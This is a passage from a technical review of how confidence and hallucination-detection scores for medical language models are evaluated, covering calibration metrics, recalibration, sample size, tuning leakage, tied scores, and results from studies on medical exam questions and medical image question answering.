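Expected calibration error (ECE) compares the stated confidence with the actual accuracy. The tester divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and places each output in the bin for its confidence. For *n* outputs,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where |*B_m*| is the number of outputs in bin *m*, and acc and conf are their accuracy and average confidence. Adaptive calibration error (ACE) uses the same comparison but, as *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes, gives every bin the same number of outputs.

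The choice of bins matters when most confidences are high. For example, a model might give half its answers 98% confidence and get 90% of them right, and give the other half 92% confidence and get all of them right. With bins 10 points wide, every answer is in the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so ECE is 0. If the answers are instead split by confidence into two bins with the same number of answers, each bin has an error of 8 points, and the answers in the more confident bin are less accurate.

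In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) rely mainly on ACE because the models they tested, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, put most of their answers near 100% confidence. This leaves too few answers in the lower ECE bins for reliable estimates. Neither statistic can be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. For Qwen3-VL-8B, that gap was 0.338, while ECE was 0.340 and ACE was 0.338, so the two errors show almost nothing beyond the model's average overconfidence.

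For scores that are not probabilities, such as semantic entropy, expected calibration error (ECE) depends partly on how the scores are rescaled. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) rescales its scores to the range from 0 to 1 before calculating ECE. A different rescaling could change the ECE without changing which outputs rank highest.

### Why recalibration leaves the ranking unchanged

Platt scaling is a common way to correct overconfidence. It fits a curve to labelled examples and replaces each score *s* with

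$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

If *a* is positive, a higher *s* always gives a higher *p*. Every pair of outputs stays in the same order, so AUROC, the areas, Spearman correlation and rank-calibration error are unchanged. Pearson correlation can change because the curve isn't a straight line.

If the first ten answers had confidences of 99%, 98% and so on down to 90%, the average would be 94.5% even though only half the answers are correct. Platt scaling could bring the average down to 50%. But the wrong answer in third place would still rank above the correct ones in fourth, fifth and seventh place, and AUROC would still be 0.84.

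Byun and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on open-ended questions about medical images. Platt scaling reduced the average ECE of the models' stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042, but AUROC for one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, stayed at 0.710.

There are several ways in which recalibration can change the order:

- If *a* is negative, Platt scaling reverses the ranking. This can happen when a score is lower for correct outputs than for wrong ones.
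- Isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls but can be flat, so it may turn neighbouring scores into ties. In the same study, this changed the AUROC of Qwen3-VL-8B's sampling-based confidence on yes/no questions from 0.551 to 0.556.
- Histogram binning replaces each score with the average accuracy of its bin. If a low bin turns out to be more accurate than a high one, the two change places.
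- Separate curves for different groups, such as yes/no and open-ended questions, can change the order of outputs from different groups.

Adding new information can also change the order of the answers. Byun and colleagues fit a version of Platt scaling with two inputs, the confidence score and the VASE score, so two answers with the same confidence can get different final scores if their VASE scores differ.

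### How many questions a test needs

The open-ended test set of VQA-RAD has 200 questions, so the most confident 1% is two answers. Because those two answers are also in every larger group, they determine about 5% of AUG or AUA, while the two least confident answers determine about 0.01%. If one of the top two changes from fully correct to fully hallucinated, AUA rises by 2.6 percentage points. For LLaVA-Med on this test set, UniVRSE's AUA was only 1.5 points better than semantic entropy's (39.0% against 40.5%), so one confident answer could have reversed their order.

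AUROC is less sensitive to individual answers but still imprecise. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, a measured AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 0.82. If only 20 of the 200 answers are wrong, the interval widens to roughly 0.64 to 0.86. More accurate models make fewer errors, so testing a detector on them with the same precision takes more questions.

A bootstrap gives an interval for any of these statistics. The tester draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two detectors, the tester calculates the difference between them in each draw. Both detectors score the same answers, so an unusually hard set of questions affects both, and the interval for the difference is often narrower than the separate intervals suggest. Huang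 and colleagues used 20 bootstrap draws, enough for a rough standard deviation but too few to find the ends of a 95% interval.

When there are several questions about each image or patient, the draws should select whole images or patients rather than individual questions. Byun and colleagues tested 1,061 English questions from SLAKE, but these cover only 96 images, or about 11 questions each. A model that misreads an image may get several of its questions wrong. If the correlation between answers about the same image is only 0.1, the 1,061 answers are about as informative about accuracy as 530 independent ones. The same applies to claims from the same report.

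Small samples also make calibration look worse than it is. If a bin has 20 answers and the true accuracy is 80%, the observed accuracy will differ from it by 7 percentage points on average. A perfectly calibrated score could therefore have an ACE of about 0.07 on 200 questions with ten bins.

Chance may explain a puzzling result from Byun and colleagues. On 670 yes/no questions, Platt scaling reduced the ECE of stated confidence to 0.038, but ACE remained at 0.109. They averaged the results over five test folds. If each fold had a fifth of the questions and ACE used ten bins, chance alone would produce an ACE of about 0.09 to 0.11. ECE may be lower because the rescaled confidences fall into a few well-filled bins.

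### Keeping tuning data apart from test data

Many detectors have settings to choose, such as the sampling temperature or the number of samples. Using the test labels to choose them makes the detector look better than it is, because the setting that scores best on one set of questions does so partly by chance. If 20 settings were equally good and their random errors were independent, the highest measured AUROC among them would be about 0.06 too high on 200 evenly split questions. Similar settings tend to have similar errors, so the real effect is usually smaller, but many published differences between detectors are even smaller.

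In *HEDGE*, Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025) compare two ways of grouping answers by meaning before calculating semantic entropy, RadFlag and VASE scores. One uses an entailment model with fixed settings. The other groups answers whose numerical representations are similar enough, and software tries 20 similarity thresholds between 0.8 and 0.99 to find the one with the highest AUROC. The researchers report choosing the threshold on validation data and keeping it fixed for the test, which avoids inflating the result. They warn that the comparison is uneven because only the second method was tuned. They treat AUROC differences of 0.01 to 0.02 as possible noise and leave confidence intervals to future work.

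CEBaG's published results are less reliable because its developers tuned it on the test labels. Recalibration also needs separate data. Byun and colleagues used cross-validation, fitting each curve on some of the questions and measuring its error on others. All questions about one image, and preferably all images of one patient, should be on the same side of the split. Otherwise the tuning and test data may share easy or difficult cases.

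The hospital also needs separate data to check its cut-off for withholding outputs. AUROC and the area measures don't depend on a particular cut-off, so a good value doesn't show that the hospital's cut-off is safe.

### Tied scores

Sampling methods often give many outputs the same score, such as a semantic entropy of 0 when all the samples agree. Stated confidence has the same problem when a model writes "95%" after most of its answers.

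AUROC counts a tied pair as half, which is the average result over all possible orders. With only one sample per question, semantic entropy is always 0, so every pair is tied. *HEDGE*, by Gautam and colleagues, reports an AUROC of 0.50 in this case under every prompt and with both ways of grouping answers.

The areas need more care because the tester has to decide which tied outputs belong to the top 1%. Some software may leave ties in the order of the data file. If the file lists the yes/no questions first and these are easier, the most confident answers will look more accurate than they are. The tester can avoid this by giving each tied output the average accuracy of its group, or by averaging the area over many random orders. Bins of equal size have a similar problem because a boundary may fall inside a large group of ties.

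Even when ties are handled correctly, AUROC can hide how poorly the score separates the top outputs. For example, 160 of 200 answers might have an entropy of 0, with 120 of them correct. If 10 of the other 40 answers are correct and the detector ranks all 10 above the 30 wrong ones, AUROC is 0.69. But the accuracy-coverage curve is flat at 75% until coverage reaches 80%, so a hospital that wants to relax its checks on the safest 20% of answers cannot use entropy to choose them. A tester should therefore report how many outputs share the highest confidence and how accurate that group is.

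## Results for medical questions answered from text

Multiple-choice exams are the simplest test of token probability, because the model's whole answer can be one letter. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with token probability on 2,522 MedQA questions from the US medical licensing exam. The researchers asked nine models for the letter of the right answer and, in the same reply, a confidence from 0 to 100, then recorded the probability each model had given to the letter it chose.

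Stated confidence was high for almost all answers from every model, with medians from 90 for Llama 3.1-70b to 100 for GPT-3.5. At the best cut-off for GPT-3.5, 95% of its correct answers and 91% of its wrong ones counted as confident. Token probability ranked the answers better than stated confidence did for all nine models. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of answers above and below the token-probability cut-off that best separated right from wrong.

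| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Correct above cut-off | Correct below cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Gemma 2-27b | 0.56 | 0.76 | 85% | 47% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 84% | 48% |
| Gemma 2-9b | 0.60 | 0.74 | 78% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1-8b | 0.56 | 0.73 | 78% | 45% |
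| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |

The paper's abstract gives a slightly different range for stated confidence, 0.52 to 0.68.

GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly. About 72% of its answers were above the confidence cut-off, including about 36 of its roughly 277 mistakes. Phi-3-Mini answered 56.5% correctly. Only about 30% of its answers were above the cut-off, and nearly one in five of those was wrong. The researchers chose the cut-offs using the same questions, so accuracy on new questions would probably be a little lower.

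For GPT-4, GPT-4o and both Gemma models, the best confidence cut-off rounded to 100%, so software that shows whole percentages would hide much of the ranking by confidence. The smaller models were also poorly calibrated. Phi-3-Mini had a calibration error above 0.40, compared with less than 0.10 for GPT-4o.

Token probability also predicted correct answers better than stated confidence did on exam questions from India, France, Taiwan and mainland China. But on the mainland Chinese questions, its AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that these small models were trained on little Chinese text, which would explain their lower accuracy on the same questions.

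All nine models date from 2024 or earlier and answered without writing out any reasoning. The researchers expect reasoning models to be harder to score because they spread a decision over many steps. Such a model may already have stated its answer in its reasoning before it writes the answer letter. The letter's probability would then be close to 1 even if the reasoning was unsound.

### Average confidence and average accuracy

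Several other studies compare averages, which makes their results easy to misread. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 licensing-exam questions from five specialties. GPT-4 reworded each question twice, which brought the total to 1,965. For each question, the models gave the four options confidence percentages that added up to 100%.

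The more accurate models tended to have lower stated confidence. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with an average confidence of 63%, while Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time with an average of 76%. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its average confidence in correct answers was −0.40.

This result is a reason not to compare confidence numbers from different models. It does not show whether the answers Qwen2-7B gives with 90% confidence are right more often than those it gives with 60%. Even if each of the 12 models ranked its own answers perfectly, the correlation across models could still be −0.40 if the weaker models gave higher numbers overall.

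The correlation is also less certain than its reported p-value of 0.001 suggests. That value is consistent with a calculation that used 60 points, one for each of 12 models in each of five specialties, but the five results from the same model are not independent. With one average per model, a correlation of this size would have a p-value of about 0.20.

The study's evidence on whether confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones is a comparison of each model's average confidence when right and when wrong. Llama-3-70B was 5.9 percentage points more confident when right, the largest difference, followed by GPT-4o at 5.4. Qwen2-7B was 1.9 points more confident when wrong. These differences were small compared with the variation in confidence from question to question, which had standard deviations of 14 to 24 points for these three models. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve,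 the AUROC would be about 0.57 for Llama-3-70B, 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.47 for Qwen2-7B.

GPT-4o's average confidence of 63% is far below the 90% or more it typically stated in the study by Bentegeac and colleagues. The two studies used different questions, but the difference in prompts probably matters more, because a model that has to divide 100% among four options will usually assign some of it to the alternatives. Testers who change the prompt will therefore probably need to reset the confidence cut-off.

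In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 for a free-text diagnosis after showing them 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of a case. The cases were 171 synthetic patients from the DDXPlus dataset, 231 doctor-patient dialogues from MediTOD and 181 MedQA questions without their answer options.

GPT-4.1's stated confidence had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with its accuracy, but its AUROC on the two sets of dialogues was only 0.68 and 0.63. The p-values are consistent with correlations calculated from six points, one for each amount of information. A model could reach a correlation of 1 by giving the same confidence to every patient with the same amount of information and raising it as more information was added. Such confidence ratings would be useful for deciding when to ask another question, but they would not help a doctor find the misdiagnosed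 patients among those with complete records.

Prompting can also raise confidence and accuracy together. In Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, eight models read 1,269 descriptions of epileptic seizures and gave a likelihood for each of seven brain regions where the seizure might have started. The confidence score was 1 minus the normalised entropy of those likelihoods, so it is 1 if a model assigns all the likelihood to one region and 0 if it rates all seven equally likely.

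Compared with a plain prompt, three prompting methods raised average confidence more than accuracy. Adding a few solved examples raised confidence by 14% and the median F1 score by 6%. Examples that included an epilepsy specialist's reasoning raised confidence by 21% and median F1 by 9%. Generating five responses and keeping the most typical one raised confidence by 35% and median F1 by 10%, though GPT-4's F1 score rose only from 52.3 to 53.4 with this method.

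Calibration also improved, which is compatible with higher confidence if the plain prompt had left the likelihoods too evenly spread. But the study does not measure whether the models located seizures correctly more often when their likelihoods were more concentrated. A hospital that adopts a new prompt could see higher confidence on every case without having a better way to choose which cases to check.

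### GPT-5 and other models from 2025

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* tested systems much closer to those now in use, though newer models have since replaced them. Researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin asked six models 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a dataset of Indian medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. In response to a second prompt, each model rated its confidence in its answer from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain").

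| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

These errors are small, and part of each is due to chance, because the researchers averaged errors calculated on batches of 100 questions. Even a perfectly calibrated model with 89% accuracy would still have an error of about 0.025 if all its confidence scores fell in one bin, and about 0.04 if they were spread evenly over three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore be better calibrated than the table suggests.

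The average error varied more between specialties than between most of these models. It was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. The researchers did not control for difficulty, so the preventive medicine questions may have been harder or more ambiguous.

The study reports accuracy and calibration but no AUROC. Confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still rank answers poorly, so these results don't show whether GPT-5's stated confidence ranks its answers any better than GPT-4o's did.

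### CHECK and the AUROC of 0.95

The highest published AUROC for MedQA is 0.95, from CHECK, a system that Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*. CHECK runs five open models, ranging from 8 billion to at least 70 billion parameters, over a fixed answer and records the probability each model gives to each token in the answer. A classifier trained on labelled examples then combines hundreds of statistics about those probabilities, including how much the five models disagree.

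That number comes from an easier task than the AUROCs of Bentegeac and colleagues. The test set had 1,273 correct answer options and 3,819 wrong ones, so CHECK was separating the right option from all three alternatives to each question, including those no good model would choose. A confidence score for a model's own answers has to separate its correct choices from its mistakes, which are usually the most plausible wrong options.

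A score can have a high AUROC across all answer options without predicting whether the chosen answer is correct. For example, if two of the three wrong options to every question are obviously wrong, a score could rate those two low and the other two options equally high. Its AUROC across all options would be about 0.83. A model choosing by this score would guess between the two high-scoring options and be right half the time. Its chosen answers would all have the same score, so the AUROC for those answers would be 0.5. CHECK does better than this, but its highest-scored option was correct for only 79% of the questions.

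In an experiment closer to practical use, Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's chosen answers by CHECK's estimate of the risk of error. Accuracy was above 96% in the safest 30% of answers and ranged from 70% to 87% across the groups that made up the riskiest 40%. They then had GPT-4o answer the riskiest 40% of questions 12 times each and took a majority vote, which raised its overall accuracy from 90.9% to 92.1%, or about 15 more correct answers. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the ranking, because there was no comparison run that did the same with a random 40% of questions.

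CHECK also scores free text. Its AUROC was again 0.95 on answers to questions about clinical trials, but the training and test examples may have made the task easier. Llama 3.3-70B wrote these answers, some with a full summary of the trial and others with only its title. The answers written with the summary were mostly correct and the others were often wrong, so the classifier could have learned to recognise answers written without evidence rather than answers that were wrong. The same Llama model also judged the answers and was one of the five models whose probabilities CHECK used.

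On disease descriptions with planted errors, CHECK had an AUROC of 0.96 for whole paragraphs and 0.76 for atomic claims from those descriptions. A paragraph that GPT-4o has rewritten to be false may contain several errors, any of which can reveal that it is false, while a single claim provides much less evidence.

### Free-text answers

Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 on women's health questions, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. The published version, *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health*, describes ten GPT-4o responses to each question from the membership exam of Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists.

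When clinical experts checked the results, the AUROC for semantic entropy rose from 0.76 to 0.97. Labelling mistakes could explain the gap. If the mistakes were random, a true AUROC of 0.97 would appear as 0.76 when about 78% of both the "correct" and the "wrong" labels were right. An easier set of questions could also raise the AUROC. The preprint also reports that clustering by meaning succeeded in only 30% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect ranking by a score that depends on clustering. A hospital should repeat the check on its own questions before relying on the 0.97.

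Physicians also verified the diagnoses in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (2026). Correct diagnoses had a median perplexity of 43 and incorrect ones 133, but the two groups overlapped widely. The AUROC was 0.67, with a 95% interval of 0.64 to 0.69.

Ren and colleagues compared 27 existing methods on free-text diagnoses. The table gives the AUROC of the best method of each type and of their own method, MedConf. GPT-4.1 has no entries for token probability because those methods need access they had only for Llama-3.1.

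| Model and cases | Token probability | Agreement among samples | Stated confidence | MedConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, DDXPlus | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1, MediTOD | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1, MedQA | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1, DDXPlus | – | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1, MediTOD | – | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1, MedQA | – | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

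Token probability was clearly the best type of confidence score on multiple-choice questions but the weakest on the two sets of dialogues. With the same model, one entropy-based version had an AUROC of 0.77 on MedQA and 0.50 on DDXPlus. Good results on exam questions therefore don't reliably predict how well a token-probability score will perform in a consultation.

MedConf is a more elaborate form of stated confidence. It retrieves medical texts about the proposed diagnosis, and the model turns them into a list of expected symptoms, each marked by importance. The model then labels each symptom as supported by the patient's information, missing from it or contradicted by it, and states a confidence based on those labels. MedConf had the highest AUROC in all six settings, although its lead over the best existing method was only 0.02 to 0.03 on MedQA. The paper's figure for Llama-3.1 on DDXPlus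 is inconsistent, appearing as 0.722 in one table and 0.772 in another.

The researchers also used the confidence scores to determine when a simulated doctor should stop asking questions. With average token probability, the consultation ended after about 5 utterances, and 24% of the diagnoses were correct. Accuracy was 36% with both stated confidence and MedConf, but consultations took 25 utterances with stated confidence and 18 with MedConf. Average token probability was high from the start, so the simulated doctor made a diagnosis before it had enough information.

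### From one letter to a paragraph

In a multiple-choice test, the model expresses its answer in a single token. The options are fixed and have no synonyms, so if the model gives "B" a probability of 0.6, the other 0.4 goes almost entirely to competing answers. Including even a little extra text makes the score a weaker predictor of accuracy. When Bentegeac and colleagues used the perplexity of the full reply, which included a set phrase and the stated confidence as well as the letter, the AUROC for Llama 3.1-70b fell from 0.84 to 0.77.

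The same problem is larger when a diagnosis is written in words. In an example from Ren and colleagues, Llama-3.1 wrote the wrong diagnosis "anticholinergic toxicity" as five tokens. The model was very unsure of the first token, "Ant", but the remaining tokens had high probabilities once the first was written. The average probability over the five tokens was 0.75, which looks reasonably confident even though the model almost didn't give this diagnosis.

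A paragraph-length answer adds explanations and supporting facts to the diagnosis, and these can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right. In the study by Dani and colleagues, an epilepsy specialist reviewed 81 of the explanations and rated 57% of GPT-4's and 30% of Mixtral-8×7B's as fully correct. The study's confidence score covered only the choice of brain region, not the explanation that a clinician would read alongside it.

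Stated confidence is easier to use across question formats, because a tester can ask the model for a number after any text. Its AUROC was 0.63 to 0.68 for GPT-4.1's diagnoses in dialogues, close to the 0.70 for GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions. At either level, using stated confidence to catch most errors would also flag many correct answers.

Another option is to ask a question about the paragraph that can be answered in one token. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each answer from a set of simulated medical conversations contained a hallucination, allowing only "yes" or "no". The majority of five such verdicts was right 96% of the time. However, GPT-4o had written both the original answers and the versions with planted errors, and the researchers treated the originals as correct.

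## Results for answers about medical images

Token probability was the best type of confidence score for exam questions that models answered with a single letter, but for questions about medical images, the average token probability of an answer often separates right answers from wrong ones less well than guessing. Asadi and colleagues tested this average, alongside their own detector CEBaG, on four open models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. They counted an answer as wrong if its GREEN score was below 1. The table gives the AUROC of average token probability.

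| Model | VQA-RAD, open questions | VQA-RAD, all questions | SLAKE | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 43.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| MedGemma-4B | 39.9% | 42.9% | 35.3% | 46.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 69.1% | 63.6% | 57.4% | 65.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 62.9% | 58.8% | 59.9% | 75.1% |

On PathVQA, the same score had an AUROC of 75.1% for LLaVA-Med and 30.5% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. A score with an AUROC of 30.5% is still informative, because reversing it would give 69.5%. But a hospital would need labelled answers from its own model to know whether a high score indicates a right or a wrong answer. This differed even between two versions of MedGemma on the same questions.

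### Why average probability can point the wrong way

Answer length could explain some of these results. Suppose a model answers one question correctly with the single token "Yes", at a probability of 0.80. It answers another question wrongly in four tokens, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.98. The 0.50 token carries the medical content, but the other three raise the average to about 0.86, so the wrong answer gets the higher confidence score. If a model's longer answers are also wrong more often, average probability will tend to rank its wrong answers above its correct ones.

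Another possibility is that some researchers entered the score the wrong way round. *V-Loop* (Jin, Liao and Xia, 2026) reports AUROCs for average token probability and average token entropy with the model Lingshu-7B. On each of six test sets, the two values add up to exactly 100%. For example, they are 45.9% and 54.1% on open questions from VQA-Med-2019, a set of radiology questions. High probability normally goes with low entropy, so the two scores should have similar AUROCs. If two scores rank the answers identically, reversing one of them makes their AUROCs add up to 100%. Chen and colleagues tested their detector VIHD with the same model and questions, and their values are almost equal, at 55.6% for probability and 55.7% for entropy.

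Liao and colleagues, who include all three V-Loop researchers, found a similar pattern in the UniVRSE results. Average probability scored below 50% in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. For HuatuoGPT-Vision on VQA-RAD, it scored 35.3%, while average entropy scored 66.7%, about as far above 50% as average probability was below it.

A single reversal can't explain the results of Asadi and colleagues, however, because correcting HuatuoGPT-Vision's 30.5% to 69.5% would also turn LLaVA-Med's 75.1% into 24.9%. Either the direction really differs between these models, or the software processed them differently.

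### VASE and UniVRSE

Liao and colleagues first tested VASE on CheXagent and LLaVA-Med. VASE compares a model's answers with and without image distortion. They used GREEN labels, with questions from VQA-RAD and MIMIC-Diff-VQA, a chest X-ray dataset in which some questions are about changes since an earlier scan. A peer reviewer put VASE's largest gain over semantic entropy at 1.3 percentage points of AUROC and considered it too small.

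UniVRSE applies the same contrast, and its later test covers more models and datasets and uses ALFA labels. Each table cell gives the AUROC of semantic entropy, then that of UniVRSE. All questions are open-ended.

| Dataset and number of questions | MedGemma-4B | LLaVA-Med-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD, 200 | 71.9%, 76.3% | 72.9%, 74.3% | 79.0%, 81.2% |
| SLAKE, 645 | 67.9%, 69.6% | 66.8%, 68.2% | 69.6%, 70.9% |
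| PathVQA, 3,357 | 57.2%, 59.2% | 63.7%, 66.2% | 60.8%, 62.9% |
| MIMIC-Diff-VQA, 7,908 | 52.4%, 52.0% | 56.3%, 58.1% | 58.3%, 60.7% |

UniVRSE scored an average of 1.9 points higher than semantic entropy. VQA-RAD has only 200 questions, so a gain of that size there could easily be due to chance. The gains of 2.0 to 2.5 points on PathVQA are more convincing because that test is much larger.

The biggest gain, 4.4 points for MedGemma on VQA-RAD, may be inflated because Liao and colleagues tested four levels of image noise on these same questions, and their default is the level that scored best. Most of the gain came from the contrast with the noisy image. Mild changes to the original image, such as cropping and rotating it, raised the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy by less than 0.1 points.

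In Liao and colleagues' table, UniVRSE had the highest AUROC in 11 of 12 settings and the lowest AUA, the average hallucinated share among the most confident answers, in 10. The exceptions were all with MedGemma, although the paper says UniVRSE consistently has the best results on both measures. On MIMIC-Diff-VQA, RadFlag (52.5%) and semantic entropy had a higher AUROC, and maximum token probability had a lower AUA (37.2%, compared with 40.4% for UniVRSE). On SLAKE, RadFlag and semantic entropy had a lower AUA.

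Even the best detector performed poorly on MIMIC-Diff-VQA, where no method scored above 61% with any of the models. A hospital that used the detectors' scores to choose which answers to check would do only slightly better than if it chose at random.

### CEBaG

CEBaG combines the spread of the token log probabilities with the size of the image's effect on the answer, and it needs no repeated answers. Asadi and colleagues compared it with other detectors in 16 settings, using the four models and four test sets in the first table of this section.

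| Detector | Average AUROC | Average AUG |
|---|---|---|
| CEBaG | 67.9% | 57.2% |
| VASE | 59.6% | 52.4% |
| RadFlag | 57.8% | 50.6% |
| Semantic entropy | 57.4% | 51.2% |
| Average token probability | 51.3% | 47.6% |

CEBaG had the highest AUROC in 13 of 16 settings. The settings are not all independent, because the full VQA-RAD set includes the open VQA-RAD questions.

Nearly half of CEBaG's average lead over VASE comes from PathVQA, where CEBaG's AUROC was 15.7 points higher on average. For HuatuoGPT-Vision, the lead was 28.8 points (82.0% vs. 53.2%). But the GREEN labels are least reliable on PathVQA. In the manual check by Liao and colleagues, the labels were correct for only 76% of HuatuoGPT-Vision's PathVQA answers.

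If half the answers were wrong and GREEN mislabelled 24% of each group at random, a perfect detector would appear to have an AUROC of only 76%. CEBaG scored higher than that, possibly because GREEN was more accurate on the 1,000 questions in this test than on the 100 in the manual check, or because GREEN's mistakes were related to CEBaG's scores.

Answer length is one possible link. In the earlier example, token spread is 0 for the one-token answer and about 0.29 for the four-token answer, so CEBaG would tend to rate longer answers as less certain. Longer answers also have more chances to lose a perfect GREEN score. This would explain why average probability ranked HuatuoGPT-Vision's answers backwards while token spread ranked them well. The researchers could test this by reporting the AUROC of answer length alone.

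The mix of question types may also help CEBaG. The SLAKE test combines 645 open questions with 416 closed ones, and short yes/no answers may get both low spread and good grades. On the open VQA-RAD questions, CEBaG's average lead over VASE was smaller, at 4.8 points. CEBaG led by 12.8 points for MedGemma-1.5 and 8.7 for HuatuoGPT-Vision. The two methods were almost level for MedGemma-4B, and VASE led by 2.6 points for LLaVA-Med.

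Most of CEBaG's performance comes from token spread. Token spread alone had an average AUROC of 67.0%, and adding the image effect raised it by only 0.9 points. The image effect raised AUG more, from 53.8% to 57.2%, which suggests that it mainly improves the ranking among the most confident answers.

The benefit also varied by model and dataset. Adding the image effect raised AUROC from 68.2% to 72.9% for MedGemma-1.5 on open VQA-RAD questions, but lowered it from 65.2% to 63.8% for LLaVA-Med on SLAKE. On PathVQA, the image effect alone scored 70.8% for MedGemma-1.5, better than the full formula's 66.6%.

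These results use CEBaG's fixed formula. Using the test labels to tune the weight of the image effect separately for each setting raised the average AUROC by four points, to 71.9%. But the best weight was positive in some settings and negative in others, and the best single weight for all settings raised the average by less than one point.

### The same detector in different papers

Semantic entropy with HuatuoGPT-Vision had an AUROC of 79.0% on the 200 open VQA-RAD questions in the UniVRSE test, but 64.1% in the CEBaG test. Other results on these questions also differ between the two tests.

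| Model | Semantic entropy, UniVRSE test | Semantic entropy, CEBaG test | RadFlag, UniVRSE test | RadFlag, CEBaG test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 79.0% | 64.1% | 78.4% | 59.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 72.9% | 63.8% | 69.5% | 65.8% |
| MedGemma-4B | 71.9% | 61.9% | 70.2% | 58.4% |

These gaps are much larger than the gains that most new detectors report. Both tests used ten samples at a temperature of 1.0, so those settings don't explain the difference. Several others might:

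- **Labels:** The UniVRSE test used the hallucinated share from ALFA, which ignores omissions. The CEBaG test counted any answer with a GREEN score below 1 as wrong, which can include omissions.
- **Answers:** The researchers generated their own answers, and different prompts could have produced different wording and different mistakes.
- **Clustering:** The two tests used different versions of the DeBERTa entailment model to group answers by meaning.
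- **Code:** Asadi and colleagues say they used the official implementations of the older detectors, but small differences in setup can remain.

Random labelling mistakes would account for only part of the gap. In the manual check, GREEN graded 93% of HuatuoGPT-Vision's VQA-RAD answers correctly. If GREEN's mistakes on the other 7% were random and half of HuatuoGPT-Vision's answers were wrong, a true AUROC of 79% would be measured as about 75%, leaving 11 of the 15 points unexplained. Systematic differences between ALFA and GREEN could have a larger effect.

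In the V-Loop test, which used GREEN labels, semantic entropy with MedGemma scored 63.3% on the open VQA-RAD questions. That is close to the 61.9% in the CEBaG test and well below the 71.9% in the UniVRSE test. Jin and colleagues took only two samples per question, which would normally lower the score, but the score was similar in the CEBaG test, which used ten. The labels therefore seem more likely than the number of samples to explain the gap with the UniVRSE result. Rescoring one set of saved answers with both ALFA and GREEN would show how much the labels matter.

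The advantage of VASE over semantic entropy also varies between papers. It averaged 2.2 points in the CEBaG test, where semantic entropy did better in 5 of the 16 settings. On open VQA-RAD questions in the VIHD test, which also used GREEN labels, the advantage was 26.1 points for the model Hulu-4B and 21.1 for Lingshu-7B.

Semantic entropy did little better than guessing in the VIHD test, with AUROCs of 50.9% and 50.4%. RadFlag scored exactly 50.0% with Hulu-4B on every test set, which suggests that it gave every answer the same score. Hulu-4B may have produced the same answer almost every time it processed the same image. VASE alters the image between samples, so the answers could still vary. A tester who sees an AUROC of exactly 50% should check whether the repeated answers differ before concluding that the detector has failed.

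### Model design and prompt wording

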